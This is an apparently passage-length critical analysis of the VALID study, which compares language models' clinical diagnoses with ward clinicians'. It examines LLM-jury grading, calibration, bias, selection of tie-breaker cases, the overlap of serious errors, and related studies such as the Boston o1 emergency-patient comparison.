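The jury judged how closely each written answer matched the panel's diagnosis, and did not diagnose the patients itself. If the panel had been wrong about a patient, the jury would have marked down a correct answer.

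Rouillard and colleagues tested the jury on 330 answers, 300 from models and 30 from the ward, that the expert panels had also marked. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with the expert panels' marks. A value of 1 means two judges ranked the answers in the same order, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

| Scale | Jury, all answers | Re-score panels, 30 answers | Jury's lead on the same 30 |
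|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Differential | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The jury's 0.68 and the human re-scorers' 0.40 come from different sets of answers, so the gap between them doesn't clearly show that the jury did better. The human figure rests on only 30 answers and could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.07 to 0.67. On the 30 answers that both marked, the jury's lead for diagnosis shrinks to 0.12, and the human re-scorers did at least as well in about a quarter of the bootstrap draws. The evidence for the jury's advantage on the reasoning scale is much stronger.

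Rank correlation is also unaffected by how high the marks are overall, and the jury marked lower than the expert panels, by an average of 0.89 points for diagnosis and 1.27 points for the differential. A second measure, weighted kappa, counts such differences as disagreement and corrects for agreement by chance. On this measure, the jury scored 0.44 for diagnosis and the human re-scorers 0.41, but on the 30 shared answers the re-scorers were slightly ahead.

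The jury appears to have matched the specialists' marks about as well as other specialists did, and possibly better. This is a weaker result than it sounds, because the specialists did not agree well with one another. But random disagreement mostly cancels out when comparing averages over 300 patients, so it matters more whether the jury ranks whole systems as the panels would. Among the eight systems that Rouillard and colleagues compared, the jury and the panels put roughly nine pairs in ten in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.78).

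The language-model jurors also marked more consistently than the human experts. When the team ran each juror 30 times on three answers, the marks for diagnosis had an average standard deviation of 0.26 to 0.47, depending on the juror. Between the expert and re-score panels, the figure was 0.92. This comparison overstates the jurors' advantage because their figures come from rerunning the same model, while the human figure compares different doctors, one pair of whom had not seen the file.

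Human marking took 12 months and covered 23 models, many of them old by the end. As a result, no expert panel marked any answers from GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Grok 4.1 for this comparison. GPT-5.1's top score in VALID therefore comes entirely from the jury. There is no obvious reason for the jury to misjudge GPT-5.1 in particular, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored nearly as high, had 54 answers in the human sample. Still, it is odd for the winner of a medical comparison to have no human marks, and a few dozen would fix this.

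### Dangerous answers that a judge rates as safe

A judge can be accurate on average and still rate a dangerous answer as safe, so Rouillard and colleagues counted severe errors. They defined a severe error as rating an answer at least three points higher for safety than the expert panel, when the panel had given it a 1 or 2. The jury made this error on 4.2% of such answers and the re-score panels on 16.7%. Rouillard and colleagues calculate a 96.3% probability that the jury's true rate is lower than the panels'.

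The human rate depends on two answers at most, because only two of the nine disputed cases went to a re-score panel. The published figures are consistent with two errors among 12 dangerous answers. If one of those two had not been counted as an error, the same calculation would give a probability of about 85%. In one of the two cases, the expert panel had noted problems with the scan reports that affected its diagnosis and marks, and the re-scorers did not have those reports. This is weak evidence that language models are safer judges than specialists.

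At least one juror missed the problem in each of eight answers. A majority of the jury missed it in five of them, and the averaged mark was still too high in four. Using three jurors from different companies evidently doesn't protect against error as well as three independent opinions would.

The jury was not at fault in some of the eight cases. In one, the panel rated an answer as dangerous because a stroke in a young patient needs different management, but the jury did not have the patient's age. In another, the panel said the model had missed tuberculosis, but the model had listed it.

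### What calibration does to the models' lead

Because the jury was stricter than the specialists, the VALID team converted the jury's marks into estimates of what a panel would have given. The team used isotonic regression, which finds the curve that best fits the panels' marks without ever falling as the juror's mark rises.

In an example with invented figures, a juror and a panel mark the same answers, and the juror gives each mark equally often.

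| Juror's mark | Panel's average mark | Calibrated mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The panel's average rises with the juror's score, except between juror scores of 3 and 4, where it dips from 4.1 to 3.9. The method does not allow a dip, so it merges the two groups and gives both 4.0. If the juror gives a model's answer a 4 and the ward's a 2, the model's answer leads by 2 points before calibration and by 0.8 afterwards.

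The team fitted a separate curve for each juror and each scale, 12 in all. Together, the curves reduced GPT-5.1's lead over the ward from 0.85 to 0.44.

Part of the reduction arises because scores cannot exceed 5. Another part arises because the jury's scores only roughly predict the panels' scores. A panel might give a 2 to some of the answers that a juror marks 2 and a 4 to others, but calibration gives them all the average of the panel's scores. This moves the scores of good and bad answers towards the middle, and the effect is larger when the jury and the panels agree less. If panels had marked every answer, GPT-5.1's lead might well have been larger than 0.44.

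That argument holds only if the jury is equally fair to ward notes and model answers. The calibration curves are based on ten model answers for every ward diagnosis, and they convert a score of 2 the same way for both. If the jury is harsher than a panel would be on ward notes in particular, calibration leaves most of that bias in place.

### Whether the jurors favour answers like their own

All three models that judged the answers were also being tested themselves. They were not told which model had written each answer, but a model might still rate answers phrased like its own more favorably.

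Rouillard and colleagues tested whether jurors favoured their own company's models by comparing the marks they gave those models' answers with the marks they gave others. The largest difference was 0.041 points, on the diagnosis scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.08. All four differences favoured the juror's own company, but none was statistically significant. Even the top of that interval, 0.08, is much smaller than the 0.37 points by which the weakest model beat the ward on S3. Each juror's marks alone also put GPT-5.1 first and the ward last.

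This is good evidence that no juror unfairly favoured its own company's models. But the test compares models only with each other, so it can't show whether the jurors treated the ward clinicians fairly. Suppose every juror adds half a point to any answer written in the full, orderly style that language models share. All ten models would gain half a point, the test would find no favouritism, and the ward clinicians would fall half a point further behind.

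The bias may not be that large, because the reference was a human diagnosis, the scale for the differential deducts marks for extra conditions, and the jury graded the models' answers severely too. The jurors also never saw the patient's file, so they could not diagnose the case themselves and favor answers that matched their own.

The direct test for bias against ward notes is to compare the jury's marks for ward diagnoses with a panel's, but the panels marked only 30 ward diagnoses. Even after allowing for the jury's strictness, its mark for a single diagnosis typically differs from the panel's by about one point, so the average difference over 30 diagnoses is uncertain by roughly 0.4 points either way. A sample this small could reveal a large bias but could easily miss one of 0.2 points, which would be enough to erase Claude 4.1 Opus's lead on the diagnosis scale. A bias of 0.4 points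 would not erase GPT-5.1's lead, which is 0.64 points.

Marking 90 more ward diagnoses would halve the uncertainty. VALID paid roughly $40 a case for a panel to make a full diagnosis, so at that rate the marking would cost at most $3,600.

### Other evidence on language models as medical judges

Researchers have quickly adopted language models as judges. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 medical studies that used them this way, of which 7 were from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

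For diagnosis, the scores of VALID's jury had a correlation of 0.68 with those of experts, close to the median of 0.69 in the thirteen studies that reported a correlation (range 0.40 to 0.94). Its kappa was 0.44, or 0.54 after calibration, below the range of 0.59 to 0.88 in the ten studies that reported kappa. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, and it's harder to agree on a five-point scale than on whether an answer is right or wrong.

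The failures that Li and colleagues collected include judges rewarding fluent text despite factual mistakes and mistaking clear organisation for completeness. These biases may put terse ward notes at a disadvantage when they are compared with a model's text. In one set of tests on summaries of clinical documents, language models sometimes matched experts' opinions less closely than BERTScore, a simple automatic measure of how similar two texts are.

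Judges also make mistakes over medical detail. In studies of diagnostic coding, judges confused long-standing conditions with newly inferred ones, which made the tested models look better than they were. Another judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed well with human annotators on ordinary medical concepts (kappa 0.78) but poorly on concepts the researchers had altered (0.24).

A judge can also look better or worse depending on which humans set the standard. In one study, a model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Local knowledge also matters. Rouillard and colleagues cite an assessment in Rwanda by Williams and colleagues (2025), in which even the best language models matched experts on only 4 of 11 criteria and missed demographic biases that local doctors noticed.

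The judges did best where the task was narrow and the marking scheme explicit. VALID's task fits that description better than most, because its jury had a written reference and defined scales and didn't have to assess empathy or tone. These studies therefore don't discredit the jury's marks, but they make a preference for fuller answers likely enough to be worth measuring.

### The tie-breaker panels

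To check the expert panels' diagnoses, the VALID team had its most senior physicians re-diagnose the 20 cases on which the models had the lowest average scores. The jury then scored the diagnoses from the models, the ward clinicians and the original expert panel against the senior physicians' diagnoses.

Nine of the ten models scored above the expert panel. GPT-5.1 had the highest S3, at 3.29, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 3.22. The panel scored 2.57, Grok 4.1 scored 2.48, and the ward clinicians scored 2.25. The bootstrap probability of being better than the panel on these cases was above 97% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 90% or less for the other models. In their August abstract, Bassett and colleagues instead report that a combination of three leading models beat the panel with a probability of 97%.

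The team concludes that some of the models' apparent errors were really errors by the panel. The result supports this well, because on these 20 patients senior doctors often ended up agreeing more with the models than with their own colleagues. VALID's reference diagnoses therefore contain mistakes, some of which lowered the models' scores.

Correcting the reference would have little effect on the main result. Even if it raised a model's score by two points in all 20 cases, the model's average over 300 cases would rise by only 0.13. The senior physicians did not re-diagnose any cases on which the models and the panel agreed, so any mistakes the models shared with the panel stayed in the reference and count in the models' favour.

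The way the team picked the cases favoured the models. Judged against the panel's own diagnosis, the panel would have scored full marks on these cases, and the models had their lowest scores in the study. Changing the reference diagnosis could do little except raise the models' scores and lower the panel's, so the gap was almost certain to narrow. The change did not have to put nine models above the panel, though, so the result is still informative.

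The senior panels also saw both the expert panel's answer and the models'. A doctor who sees two answers may choose between them, which is easier than making a diagnosis from scratch and more easily swayed by a persuasive explanation. Senior physicians who worked from the file alone would have given a more independent judgment.

### Why winning disputes need not mean being more accurate

It is tempting to conclude that if models beat specialists in most of their disputes, they must be the better diagnosticians. This is true when the disputes are all the disputes there are, or a fair sample of them. Where a model and a panel give the same diagnosis, they are right or wrong together, so the whole difference in their accuracy comes from the cases where only one of them is right:

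Model's accuracy − panel's accuracy = (cases only the model gets right − cases only the panel gets right) / all cases

Take 300 invented patients, for whom someone knows the truth.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Panel right | 225 | 45 |
| Panel wrong | 15 | 15 |

The panel is right for 270 of the 300 patients (90%) and the model for 240 (80%). In 60 cases only one of them is right, the panel in 45 (three quarters) and the model in 15. The formula gives (15 − 45) / 300, so the model is 10 percentage points worse. A senior physician who reviewed a random sample of those 60 cases would correctly conclude that the panel is better.

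Now suppose that the researchers send the senior physician only the cases in which ten different models all reject the panel's diagnosis. Most good models will reject a mistaken panel diagnosis, so all ten do so in 12 of the 15 cases that only the model gets right. When the model is wrong, some of the other nine often avoid its mistake and agree with the panel, so all ten reject the panel's diagnosis in only 8 of the 45 cases that only the panel gets right. The senior physician therefore receives 20 cases and sides with the model in 12 of them, or 60%, although the model is clearly less accurate than the panel.

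A model that is better than the panel could also produce the same 12 out of 20 if the numbers in the table were reversed. The score on disputes picked this way therefore can't show whether the model or the panel is better. A bootstrap probability of 97% can't show it either, because the bootstrap resamples the same 20 hand-picked cases.

Laboratory scientists call this problem discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one and run a third test only on the samples where the two results differ. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, notes that experts generally advise against the practice because it gives biased estimates.

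*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* is an example of treating such a result with restraint. Its researchers compared a new system for detecting respiratory infections with an existing one and found 86 results on which the two disagreed. A third test matched the new system in 55 of them (64%). The researchers published this figure but changed no results because of it. They reasoned that a third test with its own limits, run only on the disputed samples, could not establish which system had been right.

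A fair sample for VALID would be a few dozen of its 300 cases, drawn at random whether or not the models had agreed with the panel. Senior physicians would diagnose them from the file without seeing anyone's answer. This would give the first estimate of how often VALID's reference diagnoses are wrong, and whether the errors make the models look better or worse.

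## Serious errors, unanswered cases and excluded patients

A higher average score would not show that a model is safe, even if the reference diagnosis were perfect and the jury perfectly fair. For example, a ward that scores 3 on the 1-to-5 safety scale for each of ten patients averages 3.0. A model that scores 4 for nine of them and 1 for the tenth averages 3.7, but treating the tenth patient based on its answer could be fatal. VALID's averages also leave out patients for whom a model returned no answer, and they don't measure performance on the kinds of patient the team excluded from the study.

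### How often an answer was dangerous

The VALID team classed a case as a severe safety risk if the jury's average mark was below 2. By the jury's own marks, the rate was 10% or 11% for the six best models and 15% to 18% for the other four. The rate for the ward diagnoses was 22% overall (65 of 300 patients), with 20% in the Balanced cases and 23% in the Discordant ones.

The best models' advantage over the ward is too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.1 gave 29 such answers in 288 cases, less than half the ward's rate. But Grok 4.1, o4-mini and Claude 4.1 Opus were only about four or five percentage points below the ward, and with so few patients, chance alone could produce a gap that size.

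It is unclear which score the team used to count severe risks. The paper's text describes a count of low safety scores, but the caption of its table names S3, the composite that also includes the differential. If the team used S3, short notes that omit a differential would inflate the ward's rate. For example, a ward entry with a 2 for diagnosis, a 1 for a missing differential and a 2.33 for safety has an S3 of 0.40 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.40 × 2.33 = 1.93, which is below the threshold of 2 and counts as a severe risk. With a 3 for its differential, the same entry would score 2.33 and would not be counted, though the diagnosis would be no safer. The threshold is also odd, because an answer that all three jurors marked 2, meaning that major harm is probable, would not count as a severe risk.

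After the team calibrated the jury's marks to the specialists' and moved the threshold to 2.5, every rate fell below 3%. The ward clinicians then had 5 severe risks in 300 cases, and o4-mini had 5 in 291. These low rates do not show that dangerous answers were rare, because calibration moves marks towards the middle and can lift a dangerous answer above the threshold.

The specialists' own marks suggest a much higher rate. The error rates that Rouillard and colleagues published imply that the expert panels gave a safety mark of 1 or 2 to about 95 of the 330 answers they marked (29%). Many of those answers came from older and weaker models, so 29% is not an estimate for VALID's ten models, but a true rate under 3% is hard to believe.

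These percentages do not measure how many patients came to harm, because the safety scale rates a hypothetical treatment and some low marks reflect mistakes in the reference diagnosis. VALID also asked the models for diagnoses but not treatment plans, so a model was not marked down if it named the right disease but would have recommended the wrong drug.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models' treatment advice on 100 cases drawn from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated how harmful it would be to take or omit each possible action. An error counted as severe only if all three raters for that case said so. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

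More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. Doctors may find these harder to catch than a wrong drug, because an incomplete answer can look complete. The scorer was strict and often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it, so some errors would matter only to a doctor who followed the advice literally. The patients were also outpatients with puzzling but mostly less urgent problems, so the error rates don't apply to ward patients.

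Omissions were also the main problem in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, which compared physicians' and models' records of senior doctors' first ward rounds for patients with acute poisoning. The physicians' records averaged 1.38 errors each, against 2.31 for GPT-5.1, the model that came first in VALID. GPT-5.1 averaged 1.45 omissions per record and the physicians 0.68, which accounts for most of the difference. GPT-5.1 invented facts about as often as the physicians did. A model that is good at naming diseases can evidently still be worse than doctors at writing ward-round records.

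### Errors averted and errors introduced

Even a model with half the ward's rate of serious errors would prevent some of the ward's errors and make new ones on patients whom the ward had diagnosed safely. The number of each depends on how often the model and the ward make serious errors on the same patients.

In VALID, the serious-risk rate was roughly 22% for the ward and 10% for GPT-5.1. If errors at these rates were independent, both diagnoses would pose a serious risk for 2.2% of patients (0.22 × 0.10), only the ward's for 19.8% (0.22 × 0.90), and only the model's for 7.8% (0.78 × 0.10). Replacing the ward's diagnosis with the model's would then avert a serious risk for about 20% of patients and introduce one for about 8%.

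The table shows this for 1,000 patients, next to the two extremes that the same error rates allow.

| | Independent errors | Greatest possible overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 22 | 100 | 0 |
| Only the ward wrong (risk averted) | 198 | 120 | 220 |
| Only the model wrong (risk introduced) | 78 | 0 | 100 |
| Neither wrong | 702 | 780 | 680 |

In every column, the model makes 120 fewer serious errors than the ward. The two error rates determine this difference, but not how many patients are affected by both sets of errors. If the overlap is as large as possible, no patient is worse off because of the model. If there is no overlap, the model harms 100 patients who would have been safe with the ward's diagnosis. A hospital may reasonably consider an injury caused by a new machine worse than one the machine fails to prevent, and patients and courts may agree.

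For a hospital that wants a second opinion instead of a replacement, less overlap between the model's errors and the doctors' is better. If doctors saw both diagnoses and always chose the safer one, serious risks would remain only in the cases where both were wrong. There would be 22 such cases if the errors were independent, 100 if they overlapped as much as possible and none if they didn't overlap. A model that makes different mistakes from the doctors would therefore give a better second opinion than an equally accurate model that shares more of their mistakes.

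But no doctor always chooses correctly. If the ward's and the model's errors were independent, the two would differ in this way on 276 of the 1,000 patients, and the model would be safer for 198 of them (72%). A doctor who always followed the model would avert those 198 errors but make 78 new ones, while always ignoring it would avert none.

VALID has the data to fill in this table with real numbers, because its jury marked the ward's and the models' diagnoses for the same patients, but it reports only the totals.

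### How far doctors' and models' errors overlap

According to Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, no one has yet published a four-way count of this kind from a hospital's own cases. They propose that every hospital make one before it adopts a model. Clinicians would record a diagnosis without help, the model would work from the same information, and the hospital would score both against a reference.

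The errors may also not be independent. In a 1986 experiment, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same software, and each version went through a million tests. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs were hard for every program. Similarly, some patients are presumably hard for any diagnostician.

Amoei and colleagues illustrate the calculation with invented figures. A clinician is wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and a model in 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases. If the hospital finds that both were wrong in 1.5%, that is 2.1 times the expected rate. Even with 1,000 cases the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the 1.5% running from 0.9% to 2.5%.

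*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest real measurement of how often models and physicians miss the correct diagnosis. It compared 40,762 lists of diagnoses by physicians on an online platform with the answers of five models to the same 2,133 written cases. The models missed the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and when a model missed it, an individual physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time. Physicians missed it in 49% of cases, and when they did, a model had listed it 31% to 51% of the time.

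These figures allow an estimate of the overlap in errors between the physician and the model that missed the fewest diagnoses. Both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with the 17% expected if their errors were independent. The model failed in about 49% of the cases the physician missed and about 20% of those the physician got right. Each still caught many of the diagnoses the other missed. All five models date from the time of GPT-4, and newer ones miss far fewer diagnoses, so the overlap may have changed.

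If the serious errors in VALID were linked as strongly as the errors in those written cases (an odds ratio of about 4), both the ward and the model would be wrong for about 48 patients in 1,000. The model would then avert a serious risk for about 172 patients and introduce one for about 52, compared with 198 and 78 if the errors were unrelated. These figures are only a rough guide, because a missed diagnosis in a written case is not the same as a dangerous one on a ward. But the errors are more likely to be linked to some degree than not at all.

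Two smaller studies found more overlap. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial system called Doctorina, four general models and eight Polish physicians on 150 invented primary care patients. All five AI systems missed the main diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who saw the case missed it too. Physicians missed the diagnosis 43% of the time overall, so if their errors were independent of the AI systems' errors, we would expect at most three or four such cases. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Doctorina, but that has little bearing on this count. A stronger objection is that the official diagnosis of an invented case may be wrong if every physician and AI system gave a different one.

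In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 36 of 40 cases right. Most of the intermediate physicians and most of the senior physicians were also wrong on each of the four it missed, so in this sample the model would have introduced no errors relative to the majority of either group. But four failures are very few, and doctors have the least experience with rare diseases.

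Wu and colleagues found that the doctors' errors differed more from the model's. They gave doctors GPT-5.4 as an assistant and compared the doctors' plans with the model's suggestions in the conversation. If the doctors had added all of those suggestions, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or the model's.

Overlap also grows when one side sees the other's answer first. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. If the notes that VALID's models read included working diagnoses, these may also have increased overlap.

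Adding a second model is a weaker safeguard than it would be if models made errors independently. In VALID, the typical correlation between two models' scores on the same patients was about 0.59, so models tended to do badly on the same cases. Some of this correlation came from errors in the reference diagnosis, which lowered every model's score at once.

### Cases that models did not answer

The two Claude models answered about 65% of the 300 cases, mainly because of their 100-image limit. The OpenAI models and Grok answered 96% or 97%, and the Google models answered almost all. VALID's published average for each model covers only the cases that model answered.

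These averages compare the models' answers fairly, since the results were similar on the 195 cases that every model answered. But they are a poor guide to how well each model would have performed in a hospital, which also has to diagnose the patients with large files.

There are two simple ways to include those patients. One gives each missing answer the lowest mark, 1. The other fills the gap with the ward's own diagnosis, which averaged 2.50 on the full set and also on the 195 shared cases. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which answered 197 cases with an average S3 of 3.17, the results are:

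Missing answers scored as 1: (197 × 3.17 + 103 × 1) / 300 = 2.42

Ward diagnosis used instead: (197 × 3.17 + 103 × 2.50) / 300 = 2.94

| | Cases answered | Published S3 | Gaps scored as 1 | Gaps filled by the ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 288 | 3.35 | 3.26 | 3.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 197 | 3.17 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 195 | 2.87 | 2.22 | 2.74 |
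| Ward | 300 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Under the first rule, both Claude models score below the ward clinicians, so VALID's finding that every model beat them no longer holds. GPT-5.1's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro also almost disappears. This rule suits a service in which no doctor makes a diagnosis and an unanswered case leaves the patient without one, such as automated overnight file reading. It is too harsh for most hospitals, where staff would notice the error message and carry on.

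The second rule suits a model that advises ward doctors, since their diagnosis stands whenever the model gives no answer. Under this rule, both Claude models stay ahead of the ward, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet loses about a third of its lead. Its serious-risk rate rises from 11% to about 15%, because a third of the patients are counted at the ward's rate. The published averages are useful to a buyer who expects the image limit to be lifted and wants to know how good the answers would then be. A hospital could also send oversized files to a different company's model. Doing so would have kept the combined score at about 3.2.

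Anthropic raised its limit on images per request in March 2026, according to its *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. *Vision*, its guide for software developers, now lists a limit of 600 for most models, though still 100 for those that can read only shorter inputs. OpenAI now accepts 1,500 images, up from 500 when the VALID team ran its tests. Newer models from both companies should therefore accept nearly all of VALID's 300 files, provided each file also fits within the limits on total size and text length.

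A doctor using the ordinary Claude chat page would still have trouble, because the page accepts only 20 images per message. Even a model that accepts a scan may not read it well. Anthropic warns in its guide that Claude is "not designed to interpret complex diagnostic scans such as CTs or MRIs", and OpenAI gives a similar warning about CT scans in its own guide.

Most of the gaps in VALID were easy to see and predict because they depended on the size of the file. A more worrying failure is that models usually gave a diagnosis even when the file held too little information and they should have declined to answer. The scores for these diagnoses were included in the average like any others.

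### Patients whom VALID left out

VALID excluded simple cases, patients with an incomplete history and patients who had not had the essential test for their suspected condition. These exclusions made sense for the study, because simple cases would have used up specialists' time without separating good models from weak ones, and a panel cannot settle a diagnosis when much of the evidence is missing. Other studies also exclude cases, on a smaller scale. For example, *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* leaves 3 of 50 admission records out of its accuracy scores because those records had flaws.

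But real wards have many such patients. Many come in with plain pneumonia or a flare-up of a chronic lung disease. Others are too confused to give a history, arrive without papers, or wait days for a scan.

Including simple cases would almost certainly shrink the models' lead, since both sides would usually be right. In an invented example, a hospital admits 1,000 patients, of whom 400 resemble VALID's and 600 have simple cases. Among the 400, the ward makes a serious error for 88 (22%) and the model for 40 (10%). Among the 600, the ward makes one for 12 (2%) and the model for 18 (3%). The model is still safer overall, with 58 serious errors to the ward's 100, but its lead is about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 among the first 400, and it is slightly less safe than the ward for the 600 simple cases.

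The evidence suggests that models don't do worse than doctors on simple cases. In the study by Nkansah and colleagues, Doctorina beat the physicians by 20 points on the least complex cases, 32 on the middle group and 43 on the most complex. The most complex group had only 15 cases, so the widening gap could be due to chance. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* reports 12 wrong diagnoses for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, and 55 for a rare disease. The most frequent mistake with the rare disease was ignoring evidence against the chosen diagnosis. Leaving out simple cases therefore probably lowered both the models' and the ward clinicians' scores, and made the gap between them look larger than it would be across all admissions.

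The other two exclusions matter more because they removed the patients with the least information. Zhu and colleagues found that models do much worse when given only the facts known on arrival, though hindsight in the fuller versions of the cases may explain part of the difference.

Newer models seem to have a related weakness. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a Harvard study by Rao and colleagues in which models were accurate on final diagnoses but much weaker at listing the possible diagnoses. They tended to settle on a single answer too early, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models LLMs performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (2026). Settling early could do a great deal of harm when nobody has ordered the decisive scan, though it does little when the scan is already in the file.

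Doctors also do worse with less information, so the models might still do better than them. But a doctor can telephone the family if the history is missing, or examine the patient again in an hour if there is no scan. VALID can't show how a model compares with ward clinicians for patients with missing information. In a hospital short of scanners, doctors may most want help with these patients.

### Patients for whom models may do worse

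A model that is safe on average can still be unsafe for a particular group of patients. VALID's team published separate scores for the Balanced cases, the Discordant cases and the 195 cases that every model answered, but none by age, language or disease. The Boston study by Brodeur and colleagues has the same gap. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that nobody knows whether the model's errors in the Boston study were concentrated among elderly patients, people who did not speak English or patients with unusual symptoms.

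About a fifth of the patients in VALID were children, but the jury did not know any patient's age. The safety marks may therefore not reflect errors that matter only at certain ages.

Language can affect the model, the scorer or the patient's history. Nkansah and colleagues cite an experiment that gave models the same cases in more than one language. Some models did worse in Polish, while others did about as well. Rouillard and colleagues cite an assessment in Rwanda which found that language models judged text less well in Kinyarwanda than in English. Neither result applies directly to a file written in English. But if a patient in Soweto describes her pain in Zulu to a doctor who speaks it poorly, the English note may be wrong, and a model given only the note cannot detect the error.

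Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence on unusual presentations, though it is indirect. They made ten altered versions of each of their 100 cases by changing details that specialists agreed should not affect the advice, for example by adding an old illness. Every model did worse on the altered versions. Hospital patients often have several old illnesses and take many medicines, most of them unrelated to why they came in, so this weakness could matter more on a ward than in a tidy test case.

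VALID is too small to determine how any one group fares. If a fifth of its 300 patients with a reference diagnosis were children, there would be only 60 of them. At the overall rates, GPT-5.1 would have made a serious error for about 6 of these children and the ward for about 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Measuring rarer errors requires far larger samples. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a hospital must confirm the diagnosis in about 1,000 cases to expect ten examples of a serious harm that affects 1% of patients.

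## Other comparisons in which models came out ahead or behind

VALID compared models' diagnoses with those recorded at one hospital, using complete files. In other studies, models mostly did better than attending physicians in Boston, junior emergency doctors in Hangzhou and generalists working through simulated consultations. Doctors did better in a 2024 study from Munich and in a test of how people revise a suspicion when they learn something new. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different tasks and scoring rules.

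### Emergency patients in Boston

The Boston study whose 2024 preprint called its model "superhuman" appeared in *Science* in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). The published version drops the word from its title and text. According to the new abstract, the model "outperformed physician baselines" in all experiments.

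Its most important experiment used real patients. The team randomly selected 80 people who had come to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center within a two-week period and been admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 of them. The experiment excluded patients who were sent home, so the results apply only to people ill enough to be admitted.

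The team took information from each record at three points. The first was triage, where a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs a doctor, and the record held little more than age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and the nurse's note. The second was the emergency doctor's assessment, which added a history, an examination, blood results and imaging reports. The third was admission, with notes from the doctors taking over the patient's care. At each point, OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians in internal medicine listed up to five possible diagnoses. The physicians had only the written record and had not treated the patients.

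According to the preprint by Brodeur and colleagues, two other attending physicians set the reference diagnosis by separately reading each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and then meeting to settle any differences. This reference is better than VALID's in one respect, because a later visit can show that the hospital's first explanation was wrong.

The same two physicians, both study authors, then graded every list on the Bond scale from 0 to 5. A list that contains the exact diagnosis gets a 5, and one that contains something very close gets a 4. The table shows how many of the 76 patients had a list graded 4 or 5. The percentages are from the study, and the counts were calculated from them.

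| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission, where the model was two patients ahead of the better physician. The two physicians were seven patients apart there, so the choice of physician mattered more than the choice between the model and the better physician. With only two physicians, the study can't show how a typical attending would have done.

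The graders did not know who had written each list. Doctors and models format their answers differently, so the team first reduced each answer to a ranked list of disease names and had another language model spell out abbreviations, turning "PE" into "pulmonary embolism". This removed much of the advantage that a full, tidy answer has over a terse one. An emergency physician compared 100 of the converted lists with the originals and found one error.

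One grader could still sometimes recognise the source, answering "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and identifying the source correctly for 15.2%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, this grader guessed for about one list in six and was right more than nine times in ten. The other guessed for about one in eighteen and was right just over half the time. Bias in the first grader could have affected some marks, but it is unlikely to explain a lead of nine or more patients at triage, because the graders settled their disagreements by discussion.

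Before discussion, the graders gave the same grade to only 54% of the lists. Some of their disagreements were presumably over whether a diagnosis was "very close" or only helpful, which is the line between success and failure in the table.

The admission notes included the admitting doctors' assessment and plan, so the researchers could have converted those doctors' diagnoses into lists and graded them in the same way as the model's. This would have compared the model with the doctors who saw the patients, using a stronger reference diagnosis than VALID had. It would also have shown how much of the model's 81.6% at admission came from repeating what the admitting doctors had already written.

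### Criticism of the Boston study and the researchers' replies

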